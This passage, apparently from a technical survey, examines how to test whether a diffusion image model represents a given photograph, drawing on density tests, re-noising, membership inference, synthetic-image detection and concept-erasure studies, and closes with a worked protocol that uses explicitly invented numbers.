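Changing how a file encodes brightness can change the relative density of two images without changing the pictures or their probabilities. Suppose a model assigns equal density to a dark image with all 3,072 values at 0.1 and a bright one with all of them at 0.9. Raising every value to the power 2.2, roughly the conversion from stored values to physical light, makes the dark image more than $10^{3500}$ times as dense as the bright one.

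Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can give the images almost any densities. Another such change can swap the densities of a normal and an abnormal image while leaving the overall distribution the same. The typicality test is equally vulnerable because it also uses density.

They also give an example with ordinary colour values. In a picture of 15,625 pixels, nearly all the pixels are shades of black, about 16 are white and one or two are a particular dark grey. A person would pick out the white pixels, but tests based on density flag only the grey. This is because the black pixels are spread over a thousand times as many colour values as the white ones, so black and white have the same density.

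Zhang and colleagues reply that if outside images have zero density under the true distribution, no change of representation can give them a higher density than normal images. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise makes the density positive everywhere. This point is especially relevant to diffusion models, which train on images with Gaussian noise. Normal and outside images therefore overlap at least slightly at every noise level above zero.

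The probability of a region stays the same when the representation changes, provided that the region is converted along with the images. A definition of "represented" based on the probability that a sample falls near an image is therefore better founded than one based on density. Re-noising and trajectory statistics do depend on the representation, because both methods add Gaussian noise of equal strength to every value in it.

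### Testing against named alternatives

These results rule out a test that works against every alternative, but a test can still work well against an alternative specified in advance. For one normal distribution and one known alternative, the best statistic is the ratio of their densities. Changing the representation leaves this ratio the same, because it multiplies both densities by the same factor.

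For the photograph of a lighthouse, one alternative might be photographs of other lighthouses that are far from every image in a large set of the model's samples. Another might be pictures that a different model generates from the same caption. Running the test on many images of each kind shows how often it detects that kind, which can't be learned from a detection rate measured on galaxies.

A good detection rate doesn't show that the model has learned its distribution well. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a flow trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and training a second flow on 40,000 of its samples. The second flow was clearly imperfect, since it needed 3.67 bits per pixel value to encode new samples from the first, compared with 3.45 for the first flow itself. Yet it separated those samples from CelebA faces with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.96 for the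 first flow.

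## How the tests do on images whose status is known

A high AUROC against images of galaxies or house numbers shows that a test can tell two datasets apart. To show that it detects representation, we need images for which we know, independently of the test, whether the model would generate them. The closest candidates are training images that the model copies, ordinary training images, the model's own samples, and images of concepts removed from the model.

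### Memorised training images

Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, found memorised images in Stable Diffusion v1.4 by generating 175 million samples. They took the captions of the 350,000 training images with the most near-duplicates, since models copy duplicated images far more often, and generated 500 samples from each caption. Samples for the same caption normally look different, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy and compared it with the training set. To compare two samples, they cut each into 16 tiles and took the largest difference between corresponding tiles, because many unrelated samples shared a grey background that made them look alike when compared as whole images.

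This search found 94 training images that the model reproduced with a typical pixel error of at most 15% of the full range. Inspecting the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye added 13 more, which makes 107, although the paper gives the total as 109. The search identified 50 copies at the top of its ranking without a false positive.

Requiring ten near-identical samples sets a rough minimum on how often the model generates the image. An image that makes up 4% of the samples for its caption passes more than 99% of the time, but one that makes up 1% passes only about 3% of the time. So the images found this way are represented under their captions by any reasonable standard, but the search probably missed many copies that the model generates less often.

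Imagen, a larger model from Google, reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues consider this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the two searches differ because most of the 350,000 captions used to search Stable Diffusion belonged to less duplicated images. Their comparison of unusual training images is fairer. Imagen copied 3 of the 500 most unusual images, while Stable Diffusion copied none of the top 10,000.

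They also trained 16 small models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and drew about a million samples. A simple distance threshold failed here because nearly all the samples very close to a training image were blue skies or green landscapes, which are close to many other images too. So they counted a sample as a copy only if it was abnormally close to one training image compared with that image's neighbours. This left 1,280 copies, or 2.5% of the dataset. The skies are a good example of images that a model represents but hasn't memorised.

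In theory, partial re-noising should recognise a memorised image easily. Suppose a model outputs an exact copy of $x^*$ with a small probability $w$, and otherwise samples from a Gaussian with variance $s^2$ in each of $d$ directions. If $x^*$ looks like an ordinary sample from that Gaussian, then the copy is usually the best explanation of the noised image as long as

$$\frac{d}{2}\log\!\left(1 + \frac{a^2 s^2}{b^2}\right) > \log\frac{1}{w}.$$

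This is the collapse condition of Biroli and colleagues with $1/w$ in place of the number of training images. For a 32 × 32 colour image with $s^2 = 0.01$ and a copy that appears once in a million samples, the limit is a noise variance of about 0.5. At a variance of 0.3, where random denoising normally preserves only 2% of detail this fine, about 99% of draws would return the copy exactly. A few draws could therefore reveal an image that would take millions of samples to find by direct sampling.

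This assumes an exact score, and the experiments above don't check it, because they identified copies from samples alone. A real network may also have learned to produce the copy only under the original caption.

Memorising an image should also affect the score. If we give the network the clean image but set its noise-level input to $\sigma = 1$, its best estimate of the clean image is the copy itself, so it predicts almost no noise. For an ordinary image under a Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.5, a typical entry of the predicted noise would have magnitude 0.4. The density should also fall unusually sharply in every direction around an isolated copy, giving a local intrinsic dimension of zero. But plain images can show similar effects, so neither sign would reliably distinguish a copied photograph from a plain sky.

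### Ordinary training images

A diffusion model never reproduces most of its training images, but it may still denoise them slightly better than images it wasn't trained on. Membership inference attacks are attempts to use this difference to tell whether an image was in the training set. *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space* (Rao, Qu and Moyer, 2025) gives the formulas for four such attacks, each closely related to a test already described.

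| Attack | What it measures | Related test |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | Error in the network's estimate of noise added to the image | One-step reconstruction error |
| SecMI | How far one deterministic step out and back misses its starting point, after inversion to level $t$ | ODE round-trip error |
| PIA | Change in the noise prediction between the clean image and level $t$ | DiffPath's change in the prediction |
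| SimA | Size of the noise prediction when the network gets the clean image at level $t$ | MSMA at a single noise level |

PIA takes the noise prediction $\varepsilon_0$ at the clean image and evaluates the network again at $a x^* + b\varepsilon_0$, which is exactly where a single Euler step along the probability-flow ODE would land. The score is zero if the two predictions are the same, as they would be on a straight path at constant speed. In all four attacks, a low score suggests a training image.

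Membership can be easy to detect on small models. Nasr and colleagues used the likelihood ratio attack (LiRA). For each image, it fits one bell curve to the losses of models that trained on the image and another to the losses of models that didn't, then determines which curve better explains the loss of the model under test. With the 16 CIFAR-10 models, this detected 71% of training images while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Averaging over several noises and mirrored copies of the image helped most at strict cut-offs, raising the detection rate from 7% to 44% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

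The attack worked best between steps 50 and 300 of a 1,000-step schedule. Nasr and colleagues suggest that the network can denoise any image at lower noise, whether or not it was trained on that image, and denoises every image poorly at higher noise. A re-noising test needs an intermediate range of noise levels for the same reason.

### Matching members and non-members

Large models are harder to test. *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) identifies two flaws in earlier evaluations. Many used small models that had trained on each image hundreds of times. Others took the training images and the comparison images from different collections, so an attack could succeed by telling the collections apart. The paper's benchmark, CopyMark, adds three large models that had trained on each image only once, with better-matched comparison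 images. Each evaluation uses 2,500 training images and 2,500 comparison images. The table gives the AUROC of SecMI, PIA and PFAMI (another attack based on the training loss).

| Model | Training images against others | SecMI | PIA | PFAMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent face model | CelebA against FFHQ (mismatched, many passes) | 0.613 | 0.625 | 0.917 |
| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION against COCO (mismatched) | 0.699 | 0.762 | 0.587 |
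| Stable Diffusion v1.5 | LAION against LAION | 0.523 | 0.535 | 0.510 |
| CommonCanvas-XL | CommonCatalog against COCO (slight mismatch) | 0.500 | 0.518 | 0.503 |
| Kohaku-XL | Random split of one comic collection | 0.501 | 0.505 | 0.498 |

In the last three rows, the attacks perform close to chance. On the matched Stable Diffusion test, PIA detected 1.3% of training images at a false-positive rate of 1%.

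Liang and You also trained an ordinary image classifier without access to the diffusion model. On a fresh set of faces, it flagged 99.3% of the diffusion model's training images and 0.9% of the others, which is better than any of the attacks. A test can therefore score well in that comparison without using any information about the model.

The same classifier suggests that the matching is still imperfect, and that the two groups differ slightly for reasons other than the model. On the random split for Kohaku-XL, it flagged 42% of the training images and 31% of the others, when it should have flagged both groups equally often.

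Attacks that train a classifier on the diffusion network's gradients did better on the matched Stable Diffusion test. One flagged 70% of the training images and 27% of the others, compared with 46% and 39% for the classifier without access to the model. The network may therefore retain some trace of images it saw only once. But because the attack wrongly flagged 27% of the images outside the training set, its result is poor evidence of whether any one photograph was in that set.

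Newer scores are much higher. Rao and colleagues split each dataset at random, trained on one half and kept the other for comparison. SimA scored an AUROC of 0.891 on CIFAR-10, 0.847 on CelebA and 0.696 on ImageNet. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v1.4 on parts of other collections, it scored 0.937 on COCO and 0.700 on Flickr photographs. These models had trained at length on small sets, for example 100,000 steps on a subset of COCO's validation images. The results therefore don't contradict CopyMark, which tests models that saw each image once, but they suggest that repeated training can make the attacks work even when the two groups match.

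The detection rates at a low false-positive rate again look worse than the AUROCs. At a 1% false-positive rate, SimA detected 30% of the COCO training images and 2.6% of those from Flickr. The reported figures also use whichever noise level worked best, which someone testing a single image couldn't know in advance.

Rao and colleagues found that the autoencoder affects these scores too. The decoder magnifies small changes to some latent values and almost ignores others. Dropping the 40% of values the decoder was least sensitive to raised the AUROC of all four attacks on all six datasets, whereas dropping 40% at random slightly lowered SimA's. SimA also detected membership more easily for images in regions where the decoder strongly magnifies changes. These images tend to have a lot of fine detail on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but not on CelebA. Two images' scores may therefore differ partly because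 of their texture, rather than because the model memorized one more than the other.

### Why membership is not representation

A model can represent an image that isn't in its training set, such as a fresh sample from the model.

Being in the training set also doesn't guarantee that a model represents an image. Most training images left detectable traces in the CIFAR-10 models, but a million generated samples included copies of only 2.5% of the dataset. More samples or a looser distance threshold would find more matches, so the true gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Still, an image can influence the network's error at some noise level without the network generating anything close to it.

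Stable Diffusion copied duplicated images most readily, but duplicates were the hardest CIFAR-10 images for the membership attack. This is because a model trained on one copy of a picture behaves almost the same whether or not it also trained on the other. The easiest training images to detect looked very unlike the rest of CIFAR-10, and these aren't obviously the images a model would generate most often.

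A model that generalises well could produce images close to the training images as often as it produces images close to the comparison images. Even a perfect test of representation would then score 0.5, so the near-chance scores on CopyMark don't show that these statistics fail to measure representation.

### The model's own samples

A model's own samples are the clearest positive examples, because the model produced them. Some may still be images it rarely produces, so the samples count as represented only as a group. The closest evidence on how they score comes from detectors of synthetic images.

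DIRE, one of these detectors, inverts an image with a diffusion model, reconstructs it and trains a classifier on the difference between the image and its reconstruction. It relies on the observation that diffusion models reconstruct diffusion-generated images more accurately than photographs. In a model without an autoencoder, the reconstruction error must come from errors in the numerical method, as it does in SecMI.

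Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to GANs in *Model Discrepancy Learning*. They reconstructed faces with StyleGAN, a GAN, and ADM, a diffusion model, using 20 inversion steps for ADM. In the examples they show, each model precisely reconstructs the faces it generated and alters those from the other model. Their detector passes the original image and both reconstructions to a classifier.

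They compared the method with earlier detectors, which they retrained to classify faces as real, GAN-generated or diffusion-generated. The training set contained real faces and faces from StyleGAN and ADM. The table shows the percentage of real faces, and of faces from three diffusion models, that each detector classified correctly. CNNSpot uses only the original image.

| Detector | Real faces | ADM (in training set) | IDDPM (new) | LDM (new) |
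|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNNSpot, no reconstruction | 99.5 | 99.8 | 68.5 | 18.1 |
| DIRE | 96.8 | 98.3 | 91.1 | 17.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues | 99.9 | 99.3 | 97.7 | 56.1 |

DIRE recognised 98.3% of ADM's own samples and misclassified 3.2% of real faces. CNNSpot did slightly better on both without reconstructing anything, so an accuracy near 100% on the model's own samples does not show that the reconstruction helped. As with the faces in CopyMark, a classifier can learn to tell the two collections apart by how they look.

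Reconstruction did help on IDDPM, a diffusion model that the detectors had not been trained on. It is less clear what this shows about representation, because the detectors learned to recognise the output of diffusion models in general, not to tell whether ADM would generate a given face. Performance also fell when Jiang and colleagues trained on Asian faces and tested on mostly Western ones, with an average accuracy of 49.6% for DIRE and 62.9% for their own detector.

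File formats can cause the same problem. Photographs in datasets are often JPEGs, while researchers tend to save generated images as PNGs. A classifier could therefore do well by detecting JPEG compression, unless both sets have gone through the same processing.

Zeng, Hosoya and colleagues found that a diffusion model does not always reconstruct its own samples well under strong guidance. A detector that required accurate reconstruction would reject many of these samples.

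### Images of concepts removed from a model

Researchers can edit a text-to-image model so that it stops producing a chosen concept, such as churches. If the edit works, images of churches remain reachable but the model no longer represents them. Researchers can then run the same test on the same photograph in both versions, using the unedited model as a control. However, some edits may only stop the model from responding to the word "church".

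In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) tested nine editing methods on Stable Diffusion v1.4. They inverted images of each removed concept using their captions, reconstructed the images, and measured how far the likelihoods of the recovered starting noises were from those of genuine Gaussian noise. They divided this distance by the same distance for ordinary photographs from COCO. A ratio of 1 means the concept's starting noises are as close to Gaussian noise by this measure as those of the COCO photographs, and a higher ratio means they are farther away. The table gives the results for five concepts, with the range over the edited models.

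| Removed concept | Reconstruction, unedited (dB) | Reconstruction, edited (dB) | Code ratio, unedited | Code ratio, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Church | 28.71 | 28.71–28.76 | 2.06 | 1.78–2.17 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.33–32.50 | 2.17 | 1.77–2.43 |
| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.93–29.01 | 1.98 | 1.05–1.98 |
| Tench (a fish) | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.52 | 0.42–1.03 |
| Van Gogh's style | 27.61 | 27.27–27.61 | 1.76 | 1.18–1.77 |

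Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the edited models haven't forgotten the concepts. But the reconstructions are almost equally accurate in the edited and unedited models, as we would expect if inversion can reach nearly any image, whatever the model tends to generate. For tench, the accuracy figure is the same to two decimal places in all eight models, which suggests that their shared autoencoder limits accuracy.

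The code ratios have a similar problem. When a ratio is below 1, they suspect that the edit only blocked the text and left the concept in place. But the ratio for tench was already 0.52 in the unedited model. Photographs of fish probably differ from the COCO photographs in a way that affects inversion, perhaps by having smoother backgrounds.

The control images are more informative, though each is a single example. One was a photograph of a church, cut into small patches and shuffled. When it was inverted with a model edited to remove churches, the reconstruction scored only 15 decibels, compared with 26.3 for the intact photograph. The starting noise was also unusual, with a negative log-likelihood of 23,890. Genuine noise of this size averages about 23,250, with a standard deviation of about 90. The intact church scored 23,050, about two standard deviations below that average. Inversion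 can therefore reveal that a picture is grossly unnatural, at least in this case.

In the other control, a picture was generated from a very improbable starting noise and then inverted. The recovered code had a reasonable likelihood, although the reconstruction scored only 19.6 decibels. The code's likelihood alone was therefore misleading, because it did not reflect how improbable the original noise was.

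### Making the edited model fill in what is missing

Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, used tests in which the edited model generates more of the image. They studied ten kinds of object and three art styles. In their completion test, the unedited model runs the first 5 or 10 of 50 denoising steps and the edited model runs the rest. A separate classifier checks whether the finished picture contains the concept.

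This is close to partial re-noising, much like the experiment in which Biroli and colleagues finished partly denoised samples. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which the classifier recognised the removed concept. The last column gives the same percentage for unrelated concepts, to check for general damage.

| Editing method | Concept's name as prompt | Completed from step 5 | Completed from step 10 | Unrelated concepts |
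|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78.0 | 78.0 | – |
| UCE | 4.4 | 42.7 | 62.1 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 37.8 | 54.8 | 71.3 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 36.5 | 45.4 | 71.7 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 70.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.2 | 21.2 | 52.8 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 2.4 | 6.1 | 60.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 1.1 | 3.2 | 52.2 |

Inversion gave nearly the same result for every model, but completion separates them clearly. All seven edited models seem to have lost the concept when prompted with its name. Yet four of them often finish a picture of it that the unedited model has barely begun, while the model edited by gradient ascent almost never does. Gradient ascent also damaged unrelated concepts, but not enough to explain the fall in its completion rate to 1.1%.

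Part of each completion score is due to the unedited model, whose early steps may already have determined the subject. This is probably why every edited model scores higher from step 10 than from step 5. The results from step 5 are therefore better evidence about the edited model, although their starting point still contains some trace of the concept.

Lu and colleagues also hid part of an image and had the models fill it in. The classifier recognised the concept in 77.7% of the results from the unedited model and 61.7% of those from the model edited by gradient ascent, even though the edited model filled in little that was meaningful. The classifier scored the whole image, so the visible part probably accounts for most of the score. Similarity to the concept's name, measured only in the hidden region, separated the models better, falling from 29.5 in the unedited model to between 22.7 and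 26.9 in the edited ones.

Their noise-based probe adds extra randomness throughout generation and keeps the best of several attempts. The concept appeared in 30.7% of the selected images for ESD-x and 21.9% for UCE, but in only 2.7% for gradient ascent and 1.1% for STEREO. Picking the best attempt raises these rates, so they aren't estimates of how often the model would normally generate the concept. Lu and colleagues give no figure for the unedited model on this probe, so the absolute rates are hard to interpret.

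The choice of sampler seems to matter too. In the reported results for ESD-u, ESD-x and UCE, ordinary random sampling produced the concept in 13% to 20% of images, while deterministic sampling almost never did. With an exact score, both samplers would produce the same distribution of images. Unless the difference comes from how the images were selected, these edited networks no longer describe one consistent distribution, and a claim about what they represent would have to specify the sampler.

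The prompt matters for the same reason. Lu and colleagues searched for other inputs that would produce the removed concept, and succeeded for 71.2% of images after removal by UCE but only 0.6% after removal by gradient ascent. The UCE model still represents the concept under some other input, though not under the concept's own name.

### Changing the model and keeping the image

The most convincing of these experiments test the same image, or the same beginning of an image, on models that differ in a known way. LiRA compares models that did and didn't train on a photograph, and the completion test compares models before and after an edit. Because the image's simplicity and file history stay the same, they can't produce the difference in results by themselves. In tests that compare two collections of images, these properties can differ between the collections, which is how classifiers with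 no access to the diffusion model could match or beat tests that had it.

When researchers held the images fixed in this way, full inversion could not separate represented images from merely reachable ones. After they removed churches from the model, its reconstructions of churches were almost unchanged. Differences did appear when the edited model had to supply the missing content, which supports the basic idea of partial re-noising. However, this tests whether the model can finish a picture of some church, and a model could do that without ever generating the particular church in a photograph.

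Trajectory statistics have less support. SimA and its relatives respond to repeated training on an image, but that response doesn't measure how often the model generates similar images. A more direct check would be to run DiffPath and a return curve on photographs of the removed concept in both the edited and unedited models, using each model's own samples as the reference. If the edit has removed the concept without damaging the rest of the model, a test of representation should give those photographs a more abnormal score in the edited model and leave the scores of unrelated photographs unchanged.

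## Running the tests on one image and reading the result

There appears to be no standard protocol for deciding whether a text-to-image latent diffusion model represents a particular photograph. The one below draws on the controls in the studies already described and on research into detecting training data. No published study appears to have checked the whole combination on images whose status is known.

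### Published methods that come close

Rusanovsky and colleagues have the most similar aim. They count an image as forgotten when the model can no longer generate it with reasonable likelihood, which is nearly the opposite of representing it. Their method needs the model's weights and captioned images with and without the concept. But it scores the results of full inversion, which were much the same whether or not the concept had been removed.

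*Critical windows* (2024) uses the most similar method. It noises an image to step 50 of 100, denoises it ten times and averages the pixel distance between the outputs and the original. If the average is below a cut-off, it classes the image as a training image, on the reasoning that a model usually puts more probability close to images it trained on. However, the cut-off is the same for all images, so a plain sky might pass simply because it is easy to restore.

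CDI, a method for identifying copyrighted training data, tests a whole collection of images. According to *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025), CDI computes many membership statistics for each image and fits a logistic regression to combine them into one score. It then uses a t-test at the 0.01 level to check whether the suspect images score higher on average than held-out ones. Pooling many images makes weak evidence usable, but someone with a single photograph can't do this.

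Graham and colleagues released their code as ddpm-ood, and Heng and colleagues released theirs as DiffPath. Using either for this purpose would require adding the prompt, running the test on the compressed array and using the model's own samples as the reference set.

### The protocol

1. State the claim before running anything. It should name the prompt, guidance scale, sampler, distance measure, cut-off $r$ and the smallest probability $\pi$ that would count. Inversion and sampling can use different prompts, so give both. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), a benchmark for removed concepts, tests four such pairs, ranging from no prompt to the concept's name. The distance also has to respond to whatever the claim is about. When Rusanovsky and colleagues reconstructed a church photograph from shuffled patches, a classifier's score for "church" fell from 0.99 to about 0.0001, but CLIP similarity to the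 word fell by only 10%.

2. Build four control sets: the model's own samples for the prompt, held-out photographs matched to the target in subject and complexity, unrelated photographs, and synthetic textures such as stripes. Give them all the same resizing and compression. If possible, also match how common the view is. *DIME* (2026) includes a term in its membership statistic for how densely similar training images surround the candidate, and a postcard view will have more of these than an obscure headland.

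3. Encode and decode every image without adding noise. If the photograph loses the feature in question, stop, because the later steps can't test for it. Otherwise, use the decoded copies as the originals from here on.

4. Run return curves with guidance scale 1, for example at five noise levels with 16 draws each. Choose the levels using the model's own samples, so that these return neither almost perfectly nor as badly as from pure noise. Turn the errors into z-scores based on the same samples, and average them into one score per image. Fix this score in advance. If we instead picked the best of five independent levels, a p-value of 0.025 or lower would turn up by chance about 12% of the time.

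5. Compute one path statistic, such as DiffPath-1D, with the same prompt and number of steps for every image. Fit its density to the model's own samples, and treat a low density as atypical.

6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 on a comparison model that did not train on the photograph. A model released before the photograph existed is a safe choice. Compare ranks instead of raw distances, because the two models may have different autoencoders and noise schedules. A good reconstruction by full inversion can't replace this step: Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TINA+*, found that plain inversion through a network with random weights still gave recognisable targets in 48% of cases on one set of images and 86% on another.

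7. Generate many images from the prompt and search them for near neighbours of the photograph.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the photograph shows a lighthouse at dusk. The claim is that at least 1 in 1,000 samples for the prompt "a lighthouse at dusk" falls within an LPIPS distance of 0.30 of the photograph. The test uses 200 matched photographs and 200 of the model's own samples. The table, whose numbers are all invented, gives LPIPS errors for three of the five noise levels.

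| Measurement | Lighthouse | Own samples, median | Matched photographs, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder alone | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Return, noise variance 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Return, noise variance 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Return, noise variance 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Pure noise | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

The autoencoder preserves the lighthouse about as well as the other images. The lighthouse's return errors are typical of the model's own samples but low for photographs of this kind. On the combined score, 4 of the 200 matched photographs return at least as well as the lighthouse. The lighthouse's path statistic is unremarkable.

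In the comparison model, 70 of the 200 matched photographs return at least as well as the lighthouse, so its score is not unusual there. To test the difference between the models, we calculate how much better each image scores in the tested model than in the comparison model, then rank the images by this advantage. If 6 of the matched photographs have an advantage at least as large as the lighthouse's, the lighthouse is in the top 7 of 201 images, or about 3%.

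The results so far favour the claim, but none of 10,000 samples from the prompt came within 0.30 of the photograph. The model is therefore very unlikely to produce such a close match as often as once in 1,000 samples. It may still generate the picture more rarely, or only under another caption. The outputs denoised from a noise variance of 0.6 were within 0.30 on average, but they can't count as samples because they started from a noised copy of the photograph.

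### What the rank means

The p-value counts the photograph along with its controls. If 4 of 200 controls do at least as well, the photograph is in the top 5 of 201, and

$$p = \frac{4 + 1}{200 + 1} = 0.025 .$$

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) gives the conditions under which a rank like this controls false positives. Suppose someone draws the target at random from a set $\mathcal{X}$, and the model's training doesn't depend on which image they drew. For any model, at most $k$ images can rank in the top $k$, so the chance that the target is one of them is at most $k/|\mathcal{X}|$.

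The guarantee depends on the random draw, but in practice nobody draws the test photograph at random. Someone may choose it because the model seemed to represent it, or take the control photographs later with a different camera. Zhang, Das and colleagues describe the same problem with news articles. Articles published after a model's cut-off date mention newer events, so an older article can stand out among them even if the model was never trained on it.

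One partial check of the controls is to rank the photograph among them on quantities that don't involve the diffusion model, such as file size, brightness and autoencoder error. If it is also in the top 5 on one of these, the controls aren't well matched. Ordinary ranks on all of them don't prove a good match, but they rule out some obvious explanations.

Another objection is that a model may return an image well without having trained on it, though this matters less for representation than for membership. A model trained without the Harry Potter books would still assign their text a higher probability than the same text with another hero's name, because so much else on the web mentions Harry Potter. A famous photograph may likewise lead many people to take the same picture, and a model trained on theirs could return the original well. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership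 Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often mistake close neighbours of training images for training images. These are errors in a test of whether the model trained on this exact photograph, but if the model generates pictures close to the photograph, it represents it whether or not it trained on it.

A high p-value is not evidence against representation. If the model represents lighthouse photographs well in general, the matched controls will also return well, and the target won't stand out. Comparing the target with the model's own samples helps, because an image that returns worse than nearly all of them is less likely to be something the model generates.

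Anyone who tests many photographs needs a stricter cut-off. Among 1,000 photographs no different from their controls, about 25 would reach a p-value of 0.025 or lower by chance. *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) presents a method that adjusts decisions across all the images to limit the share of flagged images that are mistakes.

### From a pass to a probability

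A p-value of 0.025 does not mean that the photograph has a 97.5% chance of being represented. That chance also depends on how often the test passes represented images and on how common they are among the candidates. Suppose the test passes 90% of represented images and 5% of the others, and 10% of candidates are represented. Then of 1,000 candidates:

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| Represented (100) | 90 | 10 |
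| Not represented (900) | 45 | 855 |

Of the 135 candidates that pass, 90 are represented, so a candidate that passes has a 67% chance of being represented. If only 1% of all candidates were represented, that chance would be 15%. A failure is more informative in this example because it lowers the chance from 10% to about 1%.

Reducing false passes can help more than catching every represented image. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue for judging membership attacks by the share of training images they detect at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or lower. If a test passed only 30% of represented images but just 0.1% of the others, an image that passed would have a 97% chance of being represented, in the same population. However, measuring a false-positive rate that low requires thousands of images known to be unrepresented, and 200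 controls can't give a p-value below 1/201, or about 0.005.

The 90% and 5% are assumptions, since no study described so far measures these rates for representation. Fresh samples from the model could give a rough estimate of the first rate, but it would probably be too high, because most of the samples would be images the model generates often. Photographs of a concept removed from the model could give an estimate of the second, provided that other tests confirm the removal. The share of candidates that are represented is harder to estimate and depends on how someone found them. Before testing, a picture that turned up in a search for copied images is much more likely to be represented than a holiday snapshot.

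### Direct sampling

Counting the samples that fall near the image directly estimates the probability in the definition of representation. Return curves and path statistics need a further argument to connect them to that probability.

At the maximum noise level, partial re-noising is the same as direct sampling. At lower noise levels, the remaining traces of the photograph guide the model toward it, so we have to infer what the model would do without them.

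Direct sampling works on known cases. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (2023) added many copies of two test images to CIFAR-10 and trained a diffusion model on the result. Both images appeared among the model's samples, and a histogram showed each sample's distance to the nearer of the two. When two comparison models started from the same noise, they produced similar but not identical pictures. Pairing samples this way makes it easier to see how the models' outputs differ.

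Finding no neighbour only limits how large the probability can be. If the true probability is $p$, the chance that $N$ independent samples all miss is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N} .$$

With 10,000 samples, the limit is low enough to reject the lighthouse claim of 1 in 1,000. Rejecting a claim of 1 in a million would take about 3 million samples. If 3 of the 10,000 samples had been near neighbours, the estimate would be 3 in 10,000, with a 95% interval from about 0.6 to 9 in 10,000.

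These limits apply only to the stated prompt, guidance scale, sampler and distance measure. If anyone knows the photograph's original caption, it is worth sampling from that too. Inspecting the few nearest samples by eye helps to catch any neighbour that the distance measure misses.

A sample can be close to the photograph without being a copy, so to test for copying we can compare the photograph's distance to its nearest sample with each matched control's distance to its own nearest sample. *CPSample* (2024) uses a related permutation test to check whether generated images lie closer to a set of training images than to other images from the same distribution.

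Sampling may also take less computation than the other steps. With five noise levels, 16 draws and an average of 25 denoising steps, one return curve takes 2,000 network evaluations. Curves for the photograph and 400 controls take 802,000 evaluations, enough to generate about 16,000 samples of 50 steps each. Sampling first therefore makes sense if the claim is about a probability of 1 in 1,000. Return curves are more useful for rarer images, at least in theory.

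### Reading the results together

Relying on one test is risky because different tests can give conflicting results for the same model. Lu and colleagues searched adversarially for prompts that would bring back a removed concept. The search succeeded for 7.2% of images with the RECE model and 6.5% with the model edited by gradient ascent, so the two removals looked about equally thorough. But when the models were given partly denoised images to complete, the concept came back far more often in the RECE model.

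The table gives the conclusion that each pattern of results supports. "Controls" means the matched photographs.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The image returns only at low noise | This is no evidence of representation, because most of the image was still visible. It is weak evidence against if the model's own samples return at higher noise. |
| The image returns at high noise, but so do the controls | The model can restore pictures of this kind. Nothing singles out this photograph, though the model may represent it along with the others. |
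| The image returns better than the controls in both models | The cause is probably the image's simplicity, its file history or a view that both models have learned. Training on this photograph is not needed to explain it. |
| The image returns better than the controls only in the tested model | This is the best evidence a return test can give that the tested model has learned this picture or close variants of it. Sampling still has to show how often the model generates it. |
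| The path statistic is atypical, but the image returns well | The evidence is mixed. Check the number of steps, the prompt and the file processing before treating the path as evidence against representation. |
| The image does not return, but near neighbours appear in the samples | The model represents the image under that prompt if the neighbours are frequent enough. The return test missed it. |

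In the last pattern, the image may be one of many that the model generates. Suppose near neighbours make up 1 in 200 samples, which satisfies a claim of 1 in 1,000. At very high noise, only about 1 in 200 draws will return to the photograph, so 16 draws will all miss it more than 90% of the time. At somewhat lower noise, the draws may still go to other plausible lighthouses, and the average similarity will be low. Recording the fraction of draws within $r$ as well as the average makes an occasional close return easier to notice.

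If the path statistic is atypical and near neighbours are frequent, the samples should again decide the matter.
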